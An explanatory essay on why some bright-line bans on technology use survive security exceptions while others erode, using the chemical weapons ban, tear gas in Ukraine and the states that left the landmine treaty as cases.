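# Which bans on uses of technology survive security exceptions, and which erode

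## What is a bright-line ban, and how do security exceptions enter it?

A bright-line ban is a rule that forbids an act outright, so that people can recognise a breach without weighing the circumstances. For example, treaties forbid poison gas, antipersonnel mines and lasers designed to blind. Some American cities forbid their police to use facial recognition, and many countries forbid the cloning of human beings. More recently, researchers and campaigners have proposed similar bans, which they call red lines, for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

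Sooner or later, an army, ministry or police force asks to be exempted from most of these bans. It agrees that the forbidden use is generally bad but says that lives or the country's safety depend on it in this case. Any provision or practice that grants such a request is a security exception. Some bans still work despite such exceptions, but others have lost much of their force.

### Rules and standards

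The opposite of a bright line is a standard, which calls for judgement and usually contains a word like "reasonable" or "proportionate". Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of speed limits. Under a 65 mph limit, a driver doing 66 has broken the law whatever the circumstances. If the law instead requires people to drive "no faster than is reasonable", a court has to consider the road conditions to decide whether a driver broke it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and a standard gets its content afterwards. Under a standard, a security service can therefore act first and argue its case later, often from facts that only it holds.

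Exceptions do not by themselves turn a rule into a standard. Korobkin imagines a law that gives a divorcing mother custody of the children unless she is addicted to drugs. The exception makes the law more complicated, but parents can still work out beforehand how it applies to them. Unpredictable exceptions can erode a rule if they become common. A speed limit remains a rule, if a slightly impure one, when judges occasionally excuse a driver who is rushing a sick friend to hospital. But if they often excuse speeding, and for all sorts of reasons, the law comes close to being a standard, even though its text has not changed.

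Legal philosophers disagree about what an exception is. Frederick Schauer held that adding an exception to a rule is no different from changing the rule. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, objects that this leaves no exceptions, because recognising an exception means keeping the rule. For Finkelstein, the "unless" clause in a sign reading "Do not enter unless authorized personnel" is part of the rule, and an exception would be a doctor running through the door to treat a heart attack.

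Drafters of bans face a practical version of this dispute. They can write exceptions for soldiers or detectives into the text, where everyone can see how far they go, or they can leave them out and trust someone to make allowances later. Schauer criticized the second approach, arguing that if officials can add exceptions when they apply a ban, in light of everything relevant, they are no longer applying a rule.

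### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for flat prohibitions in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a 1960 book on how adversaries bargain. Schelling (1980) begins with ordinary haggling. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent and falls back to 50 can hold firm there, but one who falls back to 49 seems likely to keep conceding, so the other side will wait for the next concession. Fifty works, even if it isn't the fairest figure, because both sides can see that it is the obvious place to stop, and each knows that the other sees it too. A negotiator can defend such a point by asking "If not here, where?", which wouldn't work for a point that differs from its neighbours only by degree.

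Schelling then applied this to poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have adopted other limits, such as using gas only against military personnel, allowing it only for defending forces, or requiring a warning. Schelling granted that some of these made sense and that many might have been more impartial between the two sides. But each side would have had to guess which limit the other had in mind, and one wrong guess might have ruined the chance of any limit. A rule of "no gas" avoided that guessing. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. It argues that if ten are acceptable, there is no clear reason to rule out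 an eleventh, and that once a commander may use one on a uniquely important bridge, a second target almost as compelling will turn up.

A bright-line ban does not follow harm very closely, so it has the drawback of forbidding some harmless uses. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives, but the inhibition against using nuclear weapons covered the small ones too. Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalls a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it unanimously and almost without argument, on the ground that even good nuclear explosions should still count as bad.

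Schelling observed that someone who opposes a ban may work to weaken it on occasions when it matters little, so that it is gone when it would matter a lot. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, wanted to get rid of what he called the taboo on nuclear weapons. In 1954 he and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed using atomic bombs to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and part of the attraction was apparently the precedent. A small and sympathetic exception may therefore deserve more suspicion than its size suggests.

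Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to control weapons from antiquity onwards. They found that complete bans on a weapon had mostly worked, while early twentieth-century rules that allowed submarines and bombers in some circumstances but not others had failed, as states at war widened their use to prohibited targets. Schelling would predict this, but submarines and bombers were also extremely useful, and Scharre and Lamberth rank a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to control it. Their cases therefore cannot cleanly show whether bans held because they were simple or because the banned weapons were of little use. Several intricate arms treaties between Washington and Moscow also held for years, which counts against Schelling's argument, though they needed only two parties and mostly governed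 peacetime arsenals.

Schelling was also writing about enemies who could hardly talk to each other and had no court above them. A city council and its police department can talk freely, and a judge can settle what a rule means. Schelling thought that obvious stopping points still influence people who can communicate, but less strongly. A rule that allows some drones is therefore probably less hopeless than one that allows some gas.

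### What a ban covers, and who can change it

A use ban forbids a particular use of a technology but leaves people free to make and own it. A possession ban applies earlier, to developing, producing or stockpiling the technology. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of gas in war, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also forbids states to have chemical weapons. The difference matters for security exceptions because a government under a use ban may still have the technology, trained people and a budget, and so need only an order to start using it. Under a possession ban, it would have to build a stockpile first, which takes time and which others may notice.

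Bans on AI will mostly have to be bans on particular uses. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and they doubt that "no AI" could ever be as clear as "no gas", since people cannot agree on what counts as AI. They think states could still agree to forbid specific military applications.

Bans also differ in who can loosen them. A country cannot rewrite a treaty alone, but it can usually withdraw after giving notice. A parliament can amend its own statutes. A city ordinance typically binds only the city's own departments, and the state government can often override it. A company's usage policy binds customers through a contract, and the company can rewrite the policy when it likes, perhaps because a large customer has asked.

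Scharre and Lamberth found that the legal status of agreements between states had little or no effect on their success. Governments broke binding treaties in both world wars, and they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which has limited exports of technology for making chemical and biological weapons since 1985. Legal status plausibly matters more for a police department, which may have to answer to a judge if it ignores an ordinance.

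### Six routes of erosion

Erosion is the loss of a ban's force. Apart from breaches that others tolerate, it happens by six routes.

- A scope exclusion places a whole field or body outside the law. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.
- A listed exception is a permitted case in the ban itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas on rioters, though soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.
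- A waiver is permission that an official grants case by case; an export licence is one kind. In 2025 the US Commerce Department licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had stopped that April.
- Exit means withdrawing from a ban or suspending it, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did when they left the treaty against antipersonnel mines.
- The third-party route gets the forbidden result from a body that the ban does not cover. Police in San Francisco, whose own city barred them from facial recognition, asked officers in other places to run photographs for them.
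- Redefinition reads the forbidden act narrowly, so that what someone does no longer counts as the act. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters.

In an open breach, a body bound by the ban does what the ban forbids, and no clause, permit or reading covers the act, whether or not the body admits it. For example, Bashar al-Assad's forces used poison gas on Syrians. The Syrian government denied the attacks and never claimed that any treaty allowed them. Such a breach damages a ban only if others tolerate it, whereas the six routes can weaken a ban without anyone breaking it.

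### One ban, written seven ways

A hypothetical city ordinance reads, "City police shall not use drones to watch people in public places." As it stands, the police may not fly a drone over a park or a protest march to see who is there. The table shows what each route would add.

| Route | What happens to the ban | What the police may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | The council adds: "This ordinance does not apply to national security work." | Fly over any crowd, provided the counter-terrorism unit runs the flight |
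| Listed exception | The council adds: "except to find a missing person or stop an imminent threat to life." | Search the woods for a lost child or follow a gunman, but not watch a march |
| Waiver | The council adds: "unless the chief of police approves the flight in writing." | Fly wherever the chief signs, marches included |
| Exit | The council suspends the ordinance for 90 days after a riot | Fly freely for 90 days, and longer if the council renews the suspension |
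| Third-party route | The text stays the same | Ask the county sheriff, whom the ordinance does not bind, to fly, and then watch the footage |
| Redefinition | The text stays the same, but the city's lawyer reads "watch people" as following a named person | Film the whole march from above |

Of these, only the listed exception lets residents know in advance roughly what to expect. Someone still has to decide what "imminent" means, though, and a generous reading would add redefinition to the exception. The reach of the waiver depends almost entirely on who signs it. It remains a real restriction if a judge refuses half the requests, but is little more than paperwork if the police chief who signs has never refused one. The scope exclusion may be the widest of all, although its wording looks modest. If the ordinance also requires the police to log their flights, the exclusion frees the counter-terrorism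 unit from that duty as well as from the ban, and outsiders can no longer find out how much the unit flies.

The third-party route and redefinition both leave the ordinance's text exactly as the council passed it. Drafters can try to close the third-party route by adding "or obtain footage from anyone who does". They then have to decide whether a detective may obtain the footage if the sheriff's drone happens to film a murder, and they will probably allow it through a listed exception.

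### Three measures of durability

A ban can weaken without any change to its wording, so durability has three measures: whether the text stays the same, whether those bound by the ban obey it, and how people react to a breach. The ban is still strong if violators deny the act or others condemn it, and it has weakened if violators defend the act as proper and few people object.

The measures of obedience and reaction draw on research on international norms. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) call a norm stable as long as compliance stays comparatively high and the parties still describe breaches as breaches. It erodes when breaches become widespread and people stop calling them that. Judging a norm's stability therefore requires looking at both what the parties do and what they say. In their example, torture by the United States might even strengthen the ban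 on torture if other states condemn it, or if the US government feels obliged to claim a special exemption.

They also distinguish disputes over how a norm applies to a situation, which are normal because no drafter foresees everything, from disputes over whether the norm should bind anyone at all. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that norms tend to weaken when their core claims are attacked and to stay robust under disputes over application, so long as those disputes do not become permanent. That condition is important for security exceptions, because people who redefine a ban's terms nearly always present the change as a question of application. The city's lawyer does not attack the drone ban but offers a view on what "watch" means. A court ruling on the point may make the ban clearer than before, but a police department that returns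 with a new reading every year can make it meaningless without ever opposing it.

A ban can therefore pass one measure and fail another. The drone ordinance's text could stay unchanged for twenty years while the sheriff's footage arrives every week. The reverse happened with the nuclear taboo, which held even though official policy contradicted it. In 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy document under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Schelling commented that tacit conventions can be harder to destroy than explicit ones because they exist in people's minds and not on paper.

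Obedience can also mislead as a measure, since a ban on something nobody wants will be perfectly obeyed. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, points out that scholars who weigh these dimensions differently have often reached competing conclusions about the same norms. Saying that a ban "survived" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

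### Which bans to compare

Restrictions on chemical weapons, landmines, blinding lasers, police facial recognition, technology exports and human cloning are useful to compare because they differ in ways that might matter. They include treaties, statutes, city ordinances and a licensing system. Some came before the technology was in use and others long after. Armies valued landmines highly and blinding lasers much less. Human cloning serves as a contrast because soldiers and police have hardly asked for it. The comparison also includes the limits that governments and companies have already placed on military AI, since these most closely resemble the proposed red lines.

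This set of cases includes only bans that were adopted. It leaves out proposals that died because a defence ministry objected at the start, which may be where security claims have won most often. Scharre and Lamberth's review has the same gap, since it covers attempts at arms control but not weapons that nobody tried to control. The cases here are also well known, often because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often bans erode. Secret breaches are not counted, which makes compliance look better than it is.

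The bans are also hard to compare because they differ in age. The ban on using gas in war has had a century to fail, while the first city bans on facial recognition date from 2019. With few cases that differ in many ways, several explanations will fit the same outcomes. A pattern across them is therefore better evidence of how a ban can erode than of how likely the next one is to erode.

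## Why has the ban on chemical weapons held, and where does it leak?

Governments have tightened the ban on gas in war over the past century. No state has left the current treaty, and none openly defends using poison gas, but several have used it. Syria's air force dropped it on Syrian towns, Britain blames Russian agents for a nerve-agent attack in an English city, and Ukraine reports more than 14,000 Russian attacks with tear gas and other chemicals since 2022. The Ukrainian case is the most relevant to security exceptions because it mainly involves tear gas, which the treaty lets police keep.

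### A promise not to go first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas in war. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and a number of other states joined on the condition that it would bind them only towards other members, and would stop binding them towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies broke it. For these states the ban was a promise not to use gas first, and they kept stocks of it to retaliate against anyone who did.

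Reciprocity of this kind protects only those who can retaliate. Germany and the Western Allies could, and they did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. Ethiopia could not retaliate, and Italy sprayed Ethiopian soldiers and villagers with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. Iraq and Iran had also joined it, but Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran through much of the 1980s. In 1988 Iraq also killed thousands of its own Kurdish citizens with gas at Halabja. The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas in the Iran-Iraq war but did not penalize Iraq for it.

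### A ban on having gas

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its preamble, which the University of Oslo reproduces, presents it as complementing the Geneva Protocol, but its rules are quite different. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member undertakes to destroy any chemical weapons it has and "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use them. A country attacked with gas may therefore no longer answer with gas. Article XXII forbids reservations to the convention's articles, so no state could join while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. Today 193 states belong, and Egypt and North Korea are among the few outside.

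The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of substances. Article II, as reproduced by NTI, an American arms-control group, counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against gas, and law enforcement. The types and quantities of chemicals that a state holds must fit the purpose it gives. A waterworks may therefore hold chlorine, but putting that chlorine in a bomb makes it a chemical weapon. This rule, which the University of Navarra's *The Use of Riot Control Agents* (2026) calls the General Purpose Criterion, also covers poisons invented after the treaty was written.

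Defining chemical weapons by purpose makes a bright-line ban harder to apply, because an outsider sometimes has to know what a chemical is for before calling it a breach. This is a considerable problem with tear gas but almost none with sarin, a nerve agent that nobody needs tonnes of except for weapons.

The convention also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, which inspectors then visit. The inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agent. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but no member has done so.

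The Chemical Weapons Convention contains very little that resembles a security exception. It does not exempt armed forces or secret programmes, and excluding the military would have defeated the purpose of a treaty about weapons. Article XVI does let a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", but the member must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council. No member has withdrawn. The 1998 US statute that implements the convention adds an exception by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. That provision has had little practical effect so far, but only because no state has tested it by requesting a challenge inspection.

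### Syria, Salisbury and the response to open breaches

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces kept gassing people with sarin that the government should have surrendered and with chlorine, which it could lawfully own for other purposes.

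A joint team of the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several of these attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. OPCW members responded at a special session in June 2018 by voting, over Russia's objections, to let the organisation itself identify those responsible. It then set up an Investigation and Identification Team for Syria, which by March 2026 had produced its fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita (Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW, 2026). In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The United States bombed Syrian military sites after a sarin attack in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France after a chlorine attack in 2018.

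Inspections did not stop the Syrian government from cheating, and they missed a great deal. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, a new government opened the files. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 sites, and that the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have played a part in the programme. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that at least two of the places inspectors had visited might need to be declared, and that fighting in the region had put further visits on hold (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Verification worked well for states that wanted others to see them disarm, but much less well for a government that hid parts of its programme.

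The other open breaches are poisonings. In March 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter collapsed in Salisbury after touching a nerve agent of the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. Novichok agents were not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but the convention already banned their use as weapons because it defines chemical weapons by purpose. In 2019 its members, including Russia, agreed to add them to the lists.

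The response to later cases was weaker. Doctors treated the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny for Novichok poisoning in 2020, and other members used the convention's procedure to ask Russia for an explanation. Four years later, those countries were still waiting for a credible answer, according to *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom have since concluded that he was poisoned in custody with epibatidine. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW cited their conclusion against Russia in its *Statement by the delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session*.

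In all these cases the accused government denied the act, and none argued that its security required it. The wording of the ban was therefore not weakened, and in 2018 and 2019 the member states strengthened the institution and its lists of chemicals. Compliance has been worse, and penalties have not deterred governments that have a UN Security Council veto or are protected by a country that has one.

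### The chemical that police may keep

Tear gas follows another course, because here the convention does allow some gas. Its rules fit together in three steps.

- Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends, and which is not on the convention's lists. CS, the usual tear gas, is one.
- Article I.5 obliges members "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".
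- Article II.9(d) counts "law enforcement including domestic riot control" among the permitted purposes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines neither "method of warfare" nor "law enforcement". Soldiers sometimes do police work, and police sometimes fight armed groups, so the same tear gas grenade can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether one calls the operation warfare or law enforcement. The drafters kept tear gas out of battle because a soldier who smells gas cannot tell what it is and may respond as if it were lethal.

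The United States has the best-known national interpretation of the rules on riot control agents. American forces used thousands of tonnes of CS, a tear gas, in Vietnam, often to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers, and the US government maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. When the United States ratified the protocol in 1975, President Ford signed Executive Order 11850, which renounced the first use of riot control agents in war "except in defensive military modes to save lives". The order's examples are riots among prisoners of war, attackers who hide behind civilians, rescues of downed aircrews, and convoys under attack behind the front. The president must approve any such use in advance.

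The order erodes the ban by redefinition, narrowing what counts as a method of warfare, and by putting the remaining cases under a waiver. In 1997 the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that the president leave the order unchanged. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, still complained to Congress that the rules on tear gas were a "straitjacket". American forces have made little known use of tear gas in battle since Vietnam, so the order's main effect may have been to keep a competing interpretation of the ban available to others.

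Russia stretched the law-enforcement clause in October 2002, after some 40 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. After three days, security forces pumped an aerosol through the ventilation and stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the chemical and the poor medical care that followed. The health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, an opioid anaesthetic, and British scientists later found traces of two fentanyl relatives in survivors' samples. Such drugs do not fit the definition of a riot control agent, because their effects do not fade when the victim leaves the room. Defenders of their use had to argue more broadly that "law enforcement" is not limited to riot control, so police may use other chemicals too.

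Few governments objected in public at the time, perhaps because the alternative was a massacre by the hostage-takers. Nineteen years later, in December 2021, the OPCW's members decided, over Russia's opposition, that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". In *Development and use of riot control agents*, a statement to the OPCW's members, the Bradford University researchers Crowley and Dando (2025) say that the decision binds every member. They also want the OPCW to define the chemicals and publish a list of examples, since it has done neither yet. The decision covers only aerosols, so darts and injections remain open to dispute.

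| Situation | Position under the convention |
|---|---|
| Police use tear gas on rioters at home | Allowed by Article II.9(d) |
| Soldiers use tear gas to force enemy troops out of a trench | Forbidden by Article I.5 |
| Soldiers use tear gas on rioting prisoners of war | Allowed by the US order, and defensible as law enforcement |
| Soldiers use tear gas to rescue a pilot behind enemy lines | Allowed by the US order, but hard to square with Article I.5 |
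| Police pump an anaesthetic aerosol into a besieged building | Disputed until 2021, ruled out since |

The listed exception also lets armies keep tear gas, which matters more than the borderline cases. Tear gas is banned only as a method of warfare, whereas possession of nearly every other poison is banned, so an army may lawfully keep loaded tear gas grenades and people trained to throw them. According to the University of Navarra's overview, members must declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much, in what munitions, or who has them.

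### Tear gas in the trenches of Ukraine

Ukraine first accused Russia of using chemical weapons in September 2022. According to the University of Navarra, a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. Accounts from both armies describe the same tactic of using gas to force soldiers out of a trench or dugout, then killing them in the open with other weapons. Neither the American order nor any version of the law-enforcement argument covers this use.

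Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical assistance visits, which are narrower than investigations. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples. OPCW teams checked how the investigators had handled them, examined the metadata of photographs and videos, interviewed witnesses, and sent portions of each sample to two laboratories that worked separately. The first report, OPCW (2024), covered a grenade that fell into a trench near Illinka. A soldier who went to look at it had streaming eyes for about five minutes and a blocked nose for about twenty. OPCW (2025) then covered three incidents from October 2024, and the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) covered a drone that Ukrainian soldiers shot at as it approached their dugout near Mariivka.

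| Report | Incidents | Samples from Ukraine | Where the laboratories found CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 20 September 2024 | One grenade, two of soil | The grenade and the soil beside it; one laboratory also found a trace 10 metres away |
| February 2025 | 2, 12 and 14 October 2024 | Four grenades, three of soil, two of plants | All four grenades, and soil and plants from where they lay |
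| June 2025 | 28 February 2025 | Two grenades, two of soil, two of plants, parts of a drone | Both grenades and the ground around them, with very low levels on the drone's frame |

The OPCW established that CS was on the Ukrainian front line in five incidents, but it did not establish who put it there or rule on whether anyone had used it as a weapon. These limits were deliberate. Rozei (2025), in *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, quotes the organisation's staff as saying that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". The OPCW also acknowledged smaller gaps, such as being unable to confirm the date of one soldier's photograph of a grenade in the second report.

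Ukraine's count is far larger, but nobody outside Ukraine has checked it. Ukrinform's *Ukraine presents to OPCW evidence of Russia's gross violations* reports more than 6,900 cases between February 2023 and February 2025, with over 2,100 soldiers seeking hospital treatment and three deaths. By March 2026 the figure had passed 12,500. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) puts it at about 14,000 by November 2026, 3,000 of which left troops needing medical care. These totals come from one side in a war and probably include doubtful cases, but even a tenth of them would make tear gas a routine weapon. Dutch and German intelligence services reached a similar view in 2025, calling its use "standardized and commonplace".

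The accusation about chloropicrin is more serious and has less public evidence. The convention lists chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, so it cannot count as a riot control agent. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using it against Ukrainian troops and imposed sanctions. The Kremlin called the charge baseless. The OPCW's laboratories looked for listed chemicals as well as tear gas, and their main findings were of CS and related compounds. Russia's security service has since accused Ukrainian forces of using chloropicrin, according to RT's *ФСБ по ДНР* (2026), a Russian state media report. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW (2025) told the organisation's council that Ukraine does not use even tear gas in the war.

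No international body has held an inquiry to name those responsible for chemical weapons use in Ukraine. The 2024 RUSI commentary described the options. A challenge inspection on the front line would need a ceasefire. The OPCW's director-general could set up a fact-finding mission like the one for Syria, which could examine many allegations together. Ukraine could also run its own investigation and ask the OPCW for experts, under a paragraph of the 2018 decision that no state had yet used. In November 2025, Crowley and Dando called for a fact-finding mission followed by an identification team. Ukraine instead ran its own investigation with OPCW experts, and h.ua's *Підозра полковнику РФ через застосування хімічної зброї на Дніпропетровщині* (2026) reports that it was the first country to do so.

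Ukraine's report, which reached OPCW members on 17 November 2026, drew on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel and concluded that a Russian drone dropped the tear-gas grenade of 20 September 2024. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) explains that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of samples and digital evidence consistent with OPCW standards but did not itself determine who was to blame. On 19 November, Ukrainian prosecutors named a suspect, Colonel Petr Popov, who commands a Russian air assault regiment. They allege that his troops dropped at least seven such grenades on border guards. According to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026), Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel.

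On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons. They also want the OPCW's mechanisms to identify the perpetrators, according to the Reuters account in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). The 34 countries make up fewer than a fifth of the organisation's members. Opinion looked somewhat different in a secret ballot that same week, when Russia received 46 votes and failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, as UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026) reports.

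Russia has also asked the OPCW to send experts to examine its own allegations against Ukraine, under the same article that Ukraine used, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026). Fenin's Izvestia article *Следствие везли* (2026) reports that Moscow expects the visit in 2027. The request may be an attempt to confuse the record. Still, Russia disputes who broke the rule while treating the rule itself as valid, which research on norms counts as a sign of strength. The slow response to the accusations against Russia suggests the rule is weaker. Over more than four years, members have responded with sanctions, statements and votes that cost Russia elections, yet the breach continues on a scale that comes close to being tolerated.

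### Is gas useless, or is the rule good?

One explanation for the ban's survival is that armies gave up little. Masks and suits reduce the harm from a gas attack, wind can blow the gas back, and the attacker's own troops have to wear the same clumsy gear. Explosives kill more reliably. Scharre and Lamberth rank military value as the leading influence on arms control, which fits this account. It also fits that the victims included Ethiopian villagers, Kurdish families and Syrian townspeople, who had no masks and could not retaliate.

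But gas always had some military value. Iraq's generals kept using it for years against massed Iranian infantry. The United States and Russia held most of the 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that inspectors saw destroyed. Much of that was for deterrence, but governments rarely store so much of something they think has no effect. Low military value explains why governments could give gas up, but not why a government that finds it useful still denies using it.

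The other explanation is that the ban has held because the rule is simple, inspectors check compliance, and breaking it carries a stigma. The denials support this explanation, as does the destruction of stocks that great powers could have kept. Syria is harder to explain this way, because the attacks continued there even though the rule was clear, inspectors were in the country and the stigma was intense.

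The war in Ukraine comes closest to showing whether the ban or low military value explains why chemical weapons are rarely used. Russian forces are attacking dugouts, and the University of Navarra reports that the defenders lack enough protective equipment. If military value alone decided which agents Russia used, it should prefer nerve agents to tear gas. Yet laboratories have found tear gas, and the main Western accusation beyond that is that Russia has used chloropicrin. Something other than low military value is keeping Russia from using deadlier agents. It could be stigma, fear of how the West would react, or the fact that Russia destroyed its declared nerve agents by 2017 and would have to draw on hidden stocks or make more. All three come at least partly from the ban.

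Tear gas had none of those protections. States already stocked it, its use shocks people less, and the rule against it depends on the purpose of its use. If lawful stocks are the weak point, the remedy is to restrict munitions more than chemicals. Crowley and Dando want the members to decide which delivery devices the convention prohibits, and they cite a 2023 warning from the OPCW's scientific advisers that new systems for spreading riot agents over wide areas "increasingly resemble military equipment". Police forces have much less use for a drone that can drop a CS canister into a trench than for a canister thrown by hand, and inspectors can recognise such a drone without having to establish anyone's intent.

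## Why did states bordering Russia leave the landmine ban?

The treaty on antipersonnel mines has no clause like the one that lets armies keep tear gas, and it makes no exception for police, border guards or an army about to be overrun. Five members left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, partly because leaving was their only lawful way to get mines back.

### A ban without a security exception

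By the mid-1990s, UN talks had produced only modest limits on mines because they required every state's agreement and the heaviest users refused. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, bypassed those talks in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a finished ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

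The Ottawa Convention, which the UN Mine Action Service publishes as *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, commits members "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer mines that a person sets off, or to help anyone else do so. Members must destroy their stocks within four years, and they may not attach reservations. The main listed exception lets them keep a few mines for training in detection and clearance, though Finland still held 15,851 in 2021, according to the convention's website. The ban doesn't cover mines that a vehicle sets off, so every member could keep its anti-tank mines.

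A member may leave the landmine ban if it explains its reasons and waits six months. If it is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The drafters were trying to prevent withdrawal during a war, when armies would most want to leave. But under this clause, a government that expects an invasion has to give notice at least six months before the war starts if it wants to leave in time.

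The Mine Ban Treaty worked well for most of its history, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that Finland finished destroying its one million mines in 2015 and that Poland destroyed more than a million in 2016.

### Five exits and a "suspension"

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban. They said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Two weeks later, Finland's prime minister announced that Finland intended to leave too.

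| State | Joined | Gave notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The five states gave nearly identical official reasons for leaving. Estonia cited "exceptional circumstances" created by Russia's war, and the Finnish foreign ministry's *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) cites defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment". All five promised to keep obeying the general laws of war. Their parliaments offered little opposition to withdrawal. Lithuania's voted for it 107 to none, and Finland's 157 to 18.

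The states bordering Russia left in 2025, three years after Russia invaded Ukraine and eleven years after it seized Crimea, so the invasion alone does not explain the timing. Théa Delval and Luca Rogers, writing for ICDS, a defence think tank in Tallinn, point to the treaty's rule against leaving during a war. Ukraine could not leave while it was fighting an enemy that had never joined. The states bordering Russia saw this and left while they still lawfully could.

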